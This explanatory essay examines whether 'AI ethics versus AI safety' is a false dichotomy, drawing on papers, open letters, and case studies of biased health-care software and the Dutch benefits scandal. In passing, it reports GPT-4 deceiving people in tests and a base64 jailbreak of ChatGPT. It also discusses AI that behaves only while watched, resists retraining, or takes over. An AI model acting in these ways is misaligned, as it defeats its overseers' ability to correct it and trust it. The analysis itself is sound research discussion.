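# Is "AI ethics versus AI safety" a false dichotomy? The critiques and their evidence

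## The two-camp story and the four claims its critics dispute

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research and advocacy about the harms of artificial intelligence. AI ethics centres on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and a lack of accountability among AI companies. AI safety centres on AI that fails to do what people intend, with consequences as severe as loss of human control and human extinction. Since 2022, journalists and many people inside the two fields have described them as opposed groups competing for public attention. Critics of this two-camp story say it forces an unnecessary choice.

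### Where the two fields came from

A typical project in AI ethics is an audit, in which researchers test a system on people from different groups and compare its error rates. Brauner and Chan (2023) point out in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that audits revealed bias in facial recognition. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) write in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the field grew out of studies of algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. The field has had two main conferences since 2018, one on fairness, accountability and transparency and the other on AI, ethics and society.

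A comparable piece of work in AI safety is a test for dangerous abilities. Persuasion was one of the four main categories in OpenAI's 2023 programme for monitoring its models. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains that persuasion is a concern because an AI that sought power would not need robots if it could talk people into acting for it. The alignment problem underlies such tests. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, describes it as the question of how to build systems that try to do what we want them to do.

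Bristow and colleagues trace AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory. Its modern classic is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and many of its members joined the field to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. These concerns are older than the field's current name. "AI safety" used to mean practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, an April 2023 guide to the factions. The field still has no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it alone, so for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had to collect many of its papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers.

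The two fields have different origins and publication venues, but their subject matter is harder to separate. Häggström calls the difference mostly one of emphasis and thinks the continuities have become especially clear in work on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

### How the story took hold

In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in Vox about two groups of AI researchers and why they were so divided. *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022) described one group that studied privacy and bias, such as software that refuses women the credit limits it would grant equally qualified men, and another that feared humanity would hand its future to systems it could no longer influence. Piper added that the two groups often worked on similar problems and did not have to fight, just as climate researchers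 who study today's heat waves do not usually condemn colleagues who model the worst case. Her headline mentioned the factions but not this objection. That November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, newly on leave at OpenAI to work on safety, told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, who retells the remark, finds it too pointed but truer than one might wish.

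The quarrel reached the general public through an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In it, on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter fits neither camp neatly. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, and in the same paragraph whether to risk losing control of our civilization. They wanted new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm. In the same note as Bostrom's book, they cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger language models that had become a landmark of AI ethics.

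Four of that paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded on 31 March. They agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*), but thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed these. In a longer passage, which Axbom (2023) reproduced the same day, they called the institute "longtermist", meaning that it gives great moral weight to the far future, and objected to any language that treats software as an agent: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* recommends in its opening summary that regulators concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

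Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, joined the critics, saying that a focus on hypothetical risks distracts from the regulation needed now, according to AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied to critics that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* also reports that Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter cited, objected to the citation. Her research argued that present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence, a position that did not fit the emerging story of two camps. On the day of the reply, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) already sorted the industry into factions.

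Two months later, on 30 May 2023, a one-sentence statement appeared with the signatures of more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). It said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as other societal-scale risks. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble mentioned a broad spectrum of urgent risks and explained that people find the most severe ones hard to raise. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harms that people already experience. The signed sentence included no such qualification, so anyone who read it alone could reasonably conclude that its signatories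 had ranked extinction first.

### What each camp is supposed to believe

Bristow and colleagues describe the stereotype of each camp in order to challenge it. The stereotypical ethicist cares mainly about inequality, bias and mistreated workers, traces these problems to society, and sees the excitement about AI as hype. They hold developers responsible for what they build, and reject longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited means.

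The stereotypical safety researcher is an effective altruist who cares mainly about extinction, sees the problem as technical and thinks the excitement about AI is justified. On this view, developers have some influence, but geopolitics and competition determine much of the future regardless of what any one developer does.

The material behind these portraits is mostly press coverage, personal blogs and social media posts, according to the published abstract of Bristow and colleagues' paper. It is decent evidence of how each side talks about the other but poor evidence of what members of either field believe on average. The portraits already fit badly in March 2023, when the supposed extinction camp was asking for audits and liability and the ethicists were claiming some of its demands as their own.

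### The false dichotomy, claim by claim

A false dichotomy is a choice between two options wrongly presented as exclusive and complete. The choice between siding with the ethicists and siding with the safety people is a false dichotomy if a person can side with both or neither, or stand somewhere in between. Critics have applied the idea to AI under several names. Brauner and Chan write of a "false dichotomy between ongoing harms and emergent risks", and Bristow and colleagues of a "false binary". Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, ask whether regulators should work on present or future risks and answer "Both."

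These critics are not all rejecting the same thing. The two-camp story contains four separate claims:

1. Each person belongs to one camp only.
2. The two camps cover everyone concerned.
3. The two concerns compete for attention and money.
4. The camps want different policies.

An auditor might check hiring software for discrimination against women and also fear that AI will slip out of human control within twenty years. She would be a counterexample to the claim that each person belongs to only one camp, but not to the other three claims. The two camps could still cover everyone, since she belongs to both. Her two concerns would still compete for her working time, and a foundation with one grant to give would have to choose between her projects. Her demands might not overlap either, since she could want employers to test their software for bias and, separately, a limit on the computing power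 used to train a model.

Conversely, if every auditor and every safety researcher had only one of Marta's two worries, but they all backed the same licensing law, the claim about people would be true and the claim about policies false.

Hardly anyone who tells the two-camp story means that every person fits into one camp, which a single person like Marta would disprove. They mean that most people lean heavily one way. A handful of well-known exceptions doesn't refute that, so testing it requires counting how many people do lean heavily one way.

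Other critics dispute the claim that two camps cover everyone. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, counts three. Häggström adds the accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, and argues that nobody can understand the tension between ethics and safety without considering them. *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen's primer for journalists new to the subject, describes several camps. By March 2026 Vox, where Piper had written about her two factions, was placing the AI industry on a line from accelerationists to "doomers", who expect extinction unless governments radically constrain the technology. That line still has two poles, but they are not ethics and safety. The older division persists, however, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, also writing in 2026, say it has dominated public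 and policy discussion of AI.

The main critics, then, deny different parts of the story:

| Critic | Year | Background | What the critic denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | 2022 | Journalist at Vox | That the concerns have to compete |
| Brauner and Chan | 2023 | Academics who helped to draft the extinction statement | That the concerns compete; that they call for different policies |
| Schneier on Security | 2023 | Security technologist's blog | That two camps cover everyone |
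| Tokson and colleagues | 2024 | Law professors | That the concerns compete; that they call for different policies |
| Häggström | 2024 | Mathematician, mostly on the safety side by his own account | That two camps cover everyone; he also calls the competition unproven |
| Bristow and colleagues | 2024 | An independent researcher and two academics, in London and Chicago | That each person fits one camp; that two camps cover everyone; that the camps want different policies |
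| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 2026 | Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, one also at Google DeepMind | In part, that the camps want different policies |

None of the critics denies all four claims. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh even start from one of them, defining the divide as a struggle over scarce resources such as attention and funding. Brauner and Chan collected signatures for the extinction statement, and Häggström says his heart is on the safety side. Because others call AI safety a distraction, its advocates have an obvious interest in concluding that both subjects matter. That interest doesn't count against their arguments, but it is a reason to examine the support they offer.

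Critics of the two-camp story often mix evidence that the camps overlap with reasons to create an overlap. Tokson and colleagues mostly give reasons. They argue, for instance, that a duty to red-team models (to attack them on purpose to find faults) would catch toxic output today and show how easily a more advanced system could be manipulated. If they are right, one law could serve both concerns, but that would not show that people in both camps support the law or have ever worked together for it.

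Someone can want AI ethics and AI safety to work together and still believe that they are now two separate camps. The clearest example is a reply to Piper on the Effective Altruism Forum, which has the same title as her article, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*. The reply argues that the fields are solving "vastly different problems" and have little in common, but still concludes that they ought to strike bargains with each other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls for integration and reports a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers that found the two fields only weakly connected.

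Bristow and colleagues both report an overlap and call for one. They write that the two sides support many of the same policy proposals, and they advise people to become "surprising validators" by saying publicly when they agree with the other side. This advice is useful only if such agreement often goes unspoken, and claims about unspoken agreement are easy to make and hard to check.

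## Whether present harms and future risks are separate subjects

The two-camp story is based on the assumption that present harms and future risks are separate subjects. If they overlap, sorting people by which of the two they study makes less sense. Critics disputed the assumption well before the open letters of 2023. Baum (2016), who researches global catastrophes, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody had to choose between short-term and long-term threats from AI, because some actions address both.

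*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) describes a dispute that closely resembles the later one between AI ethics and AI safety. "Futurists" wanted attention to go to the radically transformative AI of the future, and "presentists" to the AI that already existed. One presentist, the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford, had written in the New York Times that worry about an existential threat was a distraction from the sexism and racism in existing systems. Baum acknowledged that some experts agreed with both sides.

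A year later Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the apparent gap between the two sets of issues a mistake. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, then examined the labels themselves. Together with later work, these papers supply an argument with four premises:

1. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" run together several different properties of a harm.
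2. Some serious harms have a mixture of those properties and fit neither label.
3. Smaller harms can build up into an existential catastrophe.
4. Work on present problems helps with future ones, and the reverse.

If all four are true, present harms and future risks are parts of one subject. Each of them faces a serious objection.

### Four dimensions behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone compared the ways in which other writers had defined "near-term" and "long-term", and found that the definitions switched between four dimensions:

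- **Capabilities:** whether a problem comes from today's AI or from much more advanced systems.
- **Impacts:** whether it affects society now or far in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether we understand it well or are largely speculating.
- **Extremity:** whether it is one harm among many of all sizes or an exceptionally large one.

All four dimensions are matters of degree. Writers often define one label by one dimension and the supposedly opposite label by another. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, described near-term issues as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Damage that today's AI will do forty years from now fits neither description.

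Such slips have led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and feasible yet, which neither label expresses.

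One objection is that the four properties tend to occur together. Looking for the most extreme outcomes usually means accepting more speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone concede this, and suspect that the tension between extreme problems and more certain ones is a central cause of the division. The labels are therefore informative, since an issue called "long-term" will often be both uncertain and very large.

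### Three cases that fit neither label

Ordinary software can cause lasting harm. Suppose a benefits office uses software to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud, and it picks out immigrants far more often than their conduct justifies. A family that wrongly loses its income may spend years in debt, even though most people would call this a near-term problem because the technology is ordinary and an audit can measure the error. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, a question researchers may miss if they assume lasting effects come only from advanced AI.

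A government could use AI to watch its opponents, tailor propaganda to each voter and replace officials who might refuse an illegal order. Current systems can do some of this, and more capable ones would do it better. The harm would begin at once and might last for generations, because people who wanted to reverse it would have lost the means to do so.

The third case is loss of control over AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. At worst it ends in extinction, but the same kind of failure can be small. Häggström points to two early tests in which GPT-4 showed some skill at deception, one involving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites) and the other insider trading. He calls them isolated and relatively harmless, but worries about what a more capable system would do.

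| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased welfare software | Today's | Immediate, sometimes lasting decades | High | Severe for the victims, far short of extinction |
| AI-assisted concentration of power | Today's and more advanced | Beginning now, possibly lasting generations | Moderate | Potentially very high |
| Loss of control over agents | Today's for small incidents, more advanced for a takeover | Possibly within years; permanent at worst | High for small incidents, disputed for a takeover | From trivial to extinction |

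People will disagree about some of these entries, especially in the last two rows. But no plausible set of entries would sort each of the three cases neatly into "near-term" or "long-term".

A defender of the labels can reply that borderline cases do not abolish the clear ones. Biased welfare software and an AI takeover differ in nearly every way, and the people who can prevent one may know little about the other. This justifies keeping some distinction, but not organising a whole field around it, because the problems in the middle may then be neglected. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought this had happened. They classed the AI Now Institute's research as concerned with the immediate effects of current systems, and chose to work mostly on the lasting effects of current and near-future systems, which they thought others had neglected. This was their judgement, and they did not count papers.

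### How long is "long-term"?

Prunkl and Whittlestone want researchers to specify what they mean by "long-term", while Häggström wants researchers to stop using the term for AI safety. He writes that as late as 2020 and 2021, experts tended to measure the time until a critical breakthrough in decades. Ajeya Cotra's analysis, the most ambitious of that period, had a median estimate of three decades. By June 2024, when he was writing, many estimates had fallen to less than ten years, and he thought it confusing to call something "long-term" if leading experts expected it within the decade.

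His reason has become stronger since. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. A few months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given even odds of its arrival before 2029. Later in November Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Etzioni's position in 2016, as Baum summarises it, was that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention, and these forecasts put superhuman AI well within that limit.

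Many sceptics dispute such dates, and Mowshowitz gives them a section of his round-up, but their recent record is not encouraging. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred.

Still, forecasts change often, and a label that depends on them has to change too. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for a lesser milestone, the automation of programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. Häggström's argument also concerns only when advanced AI will arrive, not how long the effects of any AI will last. A wrongful debt or a captured government can be as "long-term" in its effects as anything in AI safety.

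### How small harms could add up

As shown above, no clear line separates the two sets of concerns. A stronger claim is that present harms might cause the catastrophe that AI safety researchers fear.

Most writing about existential risk from AI describes a superintelligent AI causing an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. In the standard illustration, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

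She borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A local fault disturbs one system, as when a trading error hits a financial market. The disturbance spreads through connections, because automated traders react to the error and to each other. The effects reinforce one another, and each leaves society less able to absorb the next. Finally the whole system reaches a threshold where one more shock brings it down.

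Her example is a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance has spread through both democracies and autocracies. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

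The scenario is a thought experiment. Kasirzadeh assigns it no probability and leaves computer simulations to later work. The trigger also causes much of the damage. She writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too. The scenario would support her hypothesis better if it began with a shock that today's world could survive.

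Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how COVID-19 grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now travel fast, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, as it must be for a catastrophe to count as existential.

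In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse, as if people would watch their society decay without organising against it. History suggests that people do resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. He makes the same complaint about *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Kulveit and colleagues (2025) expect people to gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them.

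This is the most serious difficulty for the accumulative hypothesis, though resistance does not always help. In one of Kasirzadeh's own examples, citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Jedlička also expects that conflict over AI could cause major disruption. Nobody has yet shown whether correction or escalation would prevail, so the hypothesis remains possible but unproven. The idea also has a precedent in AI safety. Kulveit and colleagues note that Bostrom described a slow existential catastrophe in 2002, in which evolutionary pressures erode humanity's core values over a long time.

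Even if true, Kasirzadeh's hypothesis connects only part of AI ethics to existential risk. She says that not all social risks have existential implications, and she selects those that could damage whole systems. Biased welfare software would matter in her scenario mainly because it gives people another reason to distrust the state, which is only a small part of what is wrong with it for a claimant who has lost her income.

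The two pathways would also require different safeguards. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, to prevent a sudden takeover. For accumulating harms, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share warnings, much as financial regulators do. She thinks both can fit into one framework.

### Whether work on one problem helps with the other

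Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argue that work on present harms and work on future risks are connected in practice. They say people who worry about the distant future should care about present research and policy, because early choices could affect later outcomes, and people who work on immediate problems could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. This claim is weaker than saying that both kinds of harm have the same causes, and easier to defend.

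Baum argues that some technical research is useful at any level of AI capability. He cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on unintended harms that co-author Dario Amodei considered relevant to both present and future systems. Making policy for today's AI also trains lawyers and officials to understand later systems. And if more AI researchers come to care about the social effects of their work, beginning with present effects because they are easier to take seriously, they should turn to advanced AI as it gets closer.

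Much of the work on one set of problems does not help with the other. Baum admits that some technical research serves only one side, and fixing one benefits database will probably do nothing to keep an agent under control. His prediction about researchers' concerns is also doubtful. When advanced AI became a mainstream worry in 2023, several leading critics of present harms opposed the open letters. Their opposition is an imperfect test of the prediction because they did not believe such AI was close, but it does suggest that caring about the social effects of AI is not enough to make someone worry about superintelligence.

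### Why people can still disagree

If harms differ by degree, perhaps people can compare them on one scale. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose using the risk matrix, a standard corporate risk-management tool that plots each risk by likelihood and impact. They tentatively put runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. Managers should then respond to each risk in proportion. A chemical company can clean up spills this year while it prepares for changes that threaten its whole business. A government could likewise correct bias in public services while guarding against a loss of control over water and power networks.

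The matrix makes disagreements easier to see but cannot settle them. One common measure of risk multiplies probability by consequence. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-hundred chance amounts to 80 million. Nobody can measure that probability the way an auditor measures an error rate, so two careful people can fill in the same matrix and reach opposite priorities. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that a proper assessment could substantially change their own entries.

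Some critics regard the choice of which risks to discuss as political, and think that talk of extinction serves powerful interests. Emily Bender has said that people who focus on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Sætra and Danaher see only a slim chance of a truce with such critics, perhaps like the one *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes, in which people agree on policy without settling the reasons for it.

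Moral disagreement is an obstacle as well as distrust. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that the labels reflect differences over questions such as whether we owe more to people alive today than to future generations, and whether the worst off should come first. People who share a principle can still set different priorities. Baum observes that believing all lives have equal value motivates opposition to racial bias, but also leads some futurists to neglect racial bias because they count the far larger number of people who may live later.

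Others disagree about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues 143 causal arguments about existential risk from AI, and one group of them concerns only how quickly a decisive capability could emerge. Someone who thinks physical and infrastructural limits rule out a fast takeover can accept that present harms and future risks are not sharply separate and still give priority to bias.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is an example of that position. The organisation, which investigates automated decision-making, takes short-, mid- and long-term risks seriously and rejects an exclusive focus on artificial general intelligence. But it concentrates its own work on present or near-future harms and benefits, much as one would expect if the field were split into two camps.

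## The argument that both kinds of harm have the same causes

Organisations that work on different AI problems may still be dealing with the same underlying failures. Brauner and Chan argue that they are. The most common complaint they heard about the extinction statement, which they had helped to organise, was that it distracted people from present harms. Their answer, in Time in August 2023, was that the two problems "share a common core". The argument has five steps:

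1. Developers do not know how to build AI systems that reliably do what the developers intend.
2. Competition and weak accountability reward companies for releasing systems without enough safety checks.
3. These two causes already produce harm.
4. As AI becomes more capable and more widespread, the same causes will produce much worse harm, possibly including extinction.
5. Action against the causes would therefore reduce both kinds of harm.

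For the second step they cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users after a rushed release. The fourth step rests on the economic argument that companies want to replace expensive human labour, so they will keep making AI more general and independent, even though narrower systems might be easier to control. AI could end up running much of industry, management and the military, where a mismatch between what a system does and what its makers wanted would be far more dangerous than in a chatbot.

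Brauner and Chan admit that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk, but they see enough common ground to propose four policies, including independent audits.

### Alexander's version

The blogger Scott Alexander had made a simpler version of the argument on Astral Codex Ten in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI had tried hard to stop the chatbot from making offensive remarks, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the approved kind more likely. Users quickly found ways around this training. For instance, ChatGPT would explain how to hotwire a car if someone wrote the request in base64, a way of encoding text.

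Alexander concluded that people who want less racist AI now and people who fear that AI will kill them in twenty years "need to get on the same side right away", because the leading companies cannot control their AI and so cannot deliver what either group wants. This evidence supports the first step of the argument well, because prejudice in the training data might explain a racist answer but not why an encoded request gets past a safeguard.

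Alexander's account of RLHF weakens his conclusion, however. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, needed about 6,000 examples of bad output to halve the rate at which a story-writing model produced them. If every further 6,000 examples halved the rate again, 60,000 examples would reduce a chatbot's misbehaviour from one conversation in a hundred to about one in 100,000. Many companies could accept that rate, and Alexander expected OpenAI to solve its immediate public relations problem. He thought RLHF would fail for a system whose first serious error would be a disaster, or for one clever enough to behave while people were watching and misbehave later.

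So people who want a less racist chatbot could get most of what they want from a method that does not address Alexander's main fear. He therefore overstates the case when he writes that "nobody is getting what they want" until companies can control their AI.

### The health-care algorithm

Brauner and Chan's main example of a system that went wrong unintentionally is a commercial algorithm used in American health care. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for programmes that offer people with complex needs extra appointments and more help from nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess about 200 million Americans a year.

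The original study, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that threshold Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

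The algorithm did not use race. Its manufacturer had trained it to predict medical costs, a common choice in the industry, since sicker people generally cost more to treat. It predicted costs well. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and care for White patients cost $4,995. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because Black patients received less of it. The algorithm therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap in care, including poor access to transport, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system.

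To find out how much the choice of target mattered, the team trained three new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0 per cent when it predicted avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers to correct it. They kept the model's inputs and training process but changed its target from future cost to an index that combined cost with health. Across the national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores under the old target, and 7,758 more under the new one, a reduction of 84 per cent.

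Human review only slightly increased the share of Black patients enrolled. Doctors saw the scores alongside patients' records and could decide whom to enrol. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The health-care algorithm fits Brauner and Chan's first step only loosely. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* reports Obermeyer's lesson that algorithms do what we tell them to do. The manufacturer asked for a forecast of costs and got a good one. OpenAI trained ChatGPT not to give certain answers, and it gave them anyway. A better target repaired the health-care algorithm, but OpenAI already had a reasonable target and could not get its model to meet it consistently.

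Still, people who fear extinction from AI worry about badly chosen targets too. The imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips also does exactly what its makers asked. The health-care algorithm is a small, real example of that kind of failure.

### Would the same repair work on a system that resists correction?

The repair depended on the algorithm being unable to react to the people studying and changing it. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with medical records, then helped the manufacturer change the target and check the result. A system that resisted correction might behave well during the audit and return to its old behaviour afterwards, or even try to prevent its developers from retraining it.

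The researchers could also count illnesses, which gave them a measure of need that did not come from the algorithm. For more advanced AI there may be no such measure. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned with superintelligence, quotes a 2023 statement by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. They wrote that methods such as RLHF rely on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. If an AI drew up a military plan that no officer could fully evaluate, changing its training target would not help much, because nobody could tell whether the new plan was better.

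Parts of the approach carry over. A flawed target might give an AI goals that its makers don't want, so checking targets early could prevent some resistance. Access also matters in both situations. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that outsiders usually cannot see a commercial algorithm's data or objective and have to guess why it discriminates. An investigator who suspected a model of deception would be in the same position. The health-care repair is therefore a better guide to preventing resistance than to dealing with a system that already resists.

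### The Dutch benefits scandal

Software played a smaller part in Brauner and Chan's other large example. They write that the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, using risk profiles created with AI, and pushed them into poverty. In their account, officials replaced human judgement with AI for efficiency.

The profiling was discriminatory. Officials treated dual nationality as a risk factor, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). But law and policy determined what happened to parents once officials had picked them out. A parliamentary committee set out three of these policies in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020):

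- Under the "all or nothing" approach, an error could cost parents the whole allowance.
- Under the "80/20" approach, officials investigated parents in groups and accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding people.
- If officials decided that parents had acted with malice or gross negligence, those parents could not arrange a payment plan.

The law had no hardship clause, and the administrative courts supported its harsh application until October 2019. Penalties raised one family's debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024).

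If an auditor had made the risk profiles perfectly fair, the tax authority would have selected parents without regard to nationality, but it would still have demanded ruinous repayments for small mistakes. Some families would have been spared, and others would have been harmed in their place.

The 2020 committee's findings are weak evidence about how much the software mattered, since its remit excluded risk profiles that used nationality. A second inquiry did examine discriminatory profiling, and its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), still blames the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts. Agencies had justified their budgets partly by the money they expected to recover, which encouraged them to look for fraud where there was none. A few of the report's recommendations concern data, such as a larger budget for the privacy regulator, but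 most are legal and institutional, including better legal aid and abolishing the benefits system.

Brauner and Chan are right that accountability was weak, but competition had little to do with the harm, because a tax office has no rivals. The pressure came from budget cuts and from politicians and journalists who wanted the state to be tough on fraud. To cover this case, their second cause would have to be broader, such as institutions with bad incentives and nobody to stop them. That description also fits a company racing to release a dangerous model, but it fits many failures that involve no AI, so it offers less guidance about AI in particular.

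### Present harms as practice for later ones

Some critics of the extinction statement also connect the two kinds of harm, but they draw the opposite conclusion about priorities. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* the day the statement appeared. They asked why anyone should trust us to handle future AI if we won't do the hard work of handling today's, and they wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and be ready for new ones. They also argued that a "rogue human" using AI could cause any harm we fear from a rogue AI, and was far more likely to do so at a much earlier stage.

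Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers made a similar case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema. One of the four is a vice president at Google. Their example is manipulation. An AI trying to harm humanity might have to persuade people to build power plants or deploy weapons. They think the best defence is to tackle the scams and misinformation people already face, much as companies train staff and build software to stop phishing. They add that an AI would depend on people until machines ran everything from mining to chip-making, and that people would have a chance to intervene at each major step towards such an economy.

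This argument assumes less than Brauner and Chan's, because practice can help even if the two problems have different causes. Policy for today's AI could train officials, as Baum noted, and could also give regulators legal powers to use on more dangerous systems. Rules that restrict who can use a dangerous capability might stop both criminals and AI systems from using it. Other measures would not carry over so easily. For example, there's no reason to expect the threat of prison, which deters some people, to deter software.

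Regulators also need time to learn on easier cases. Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories expected runaway AI to be some way off and to depend on a scientific advance nobody could yet foresee. But if the forecasts of November 2026 are right and AI surpasses the best human researchers in 2027, regulators would have very little time. And the chances to intervene that Richards and colleagues describe are useful only if people notice them and are willing to act. Competition, the second of Brauner and Chan's causes, is a reason to doubt that they would.

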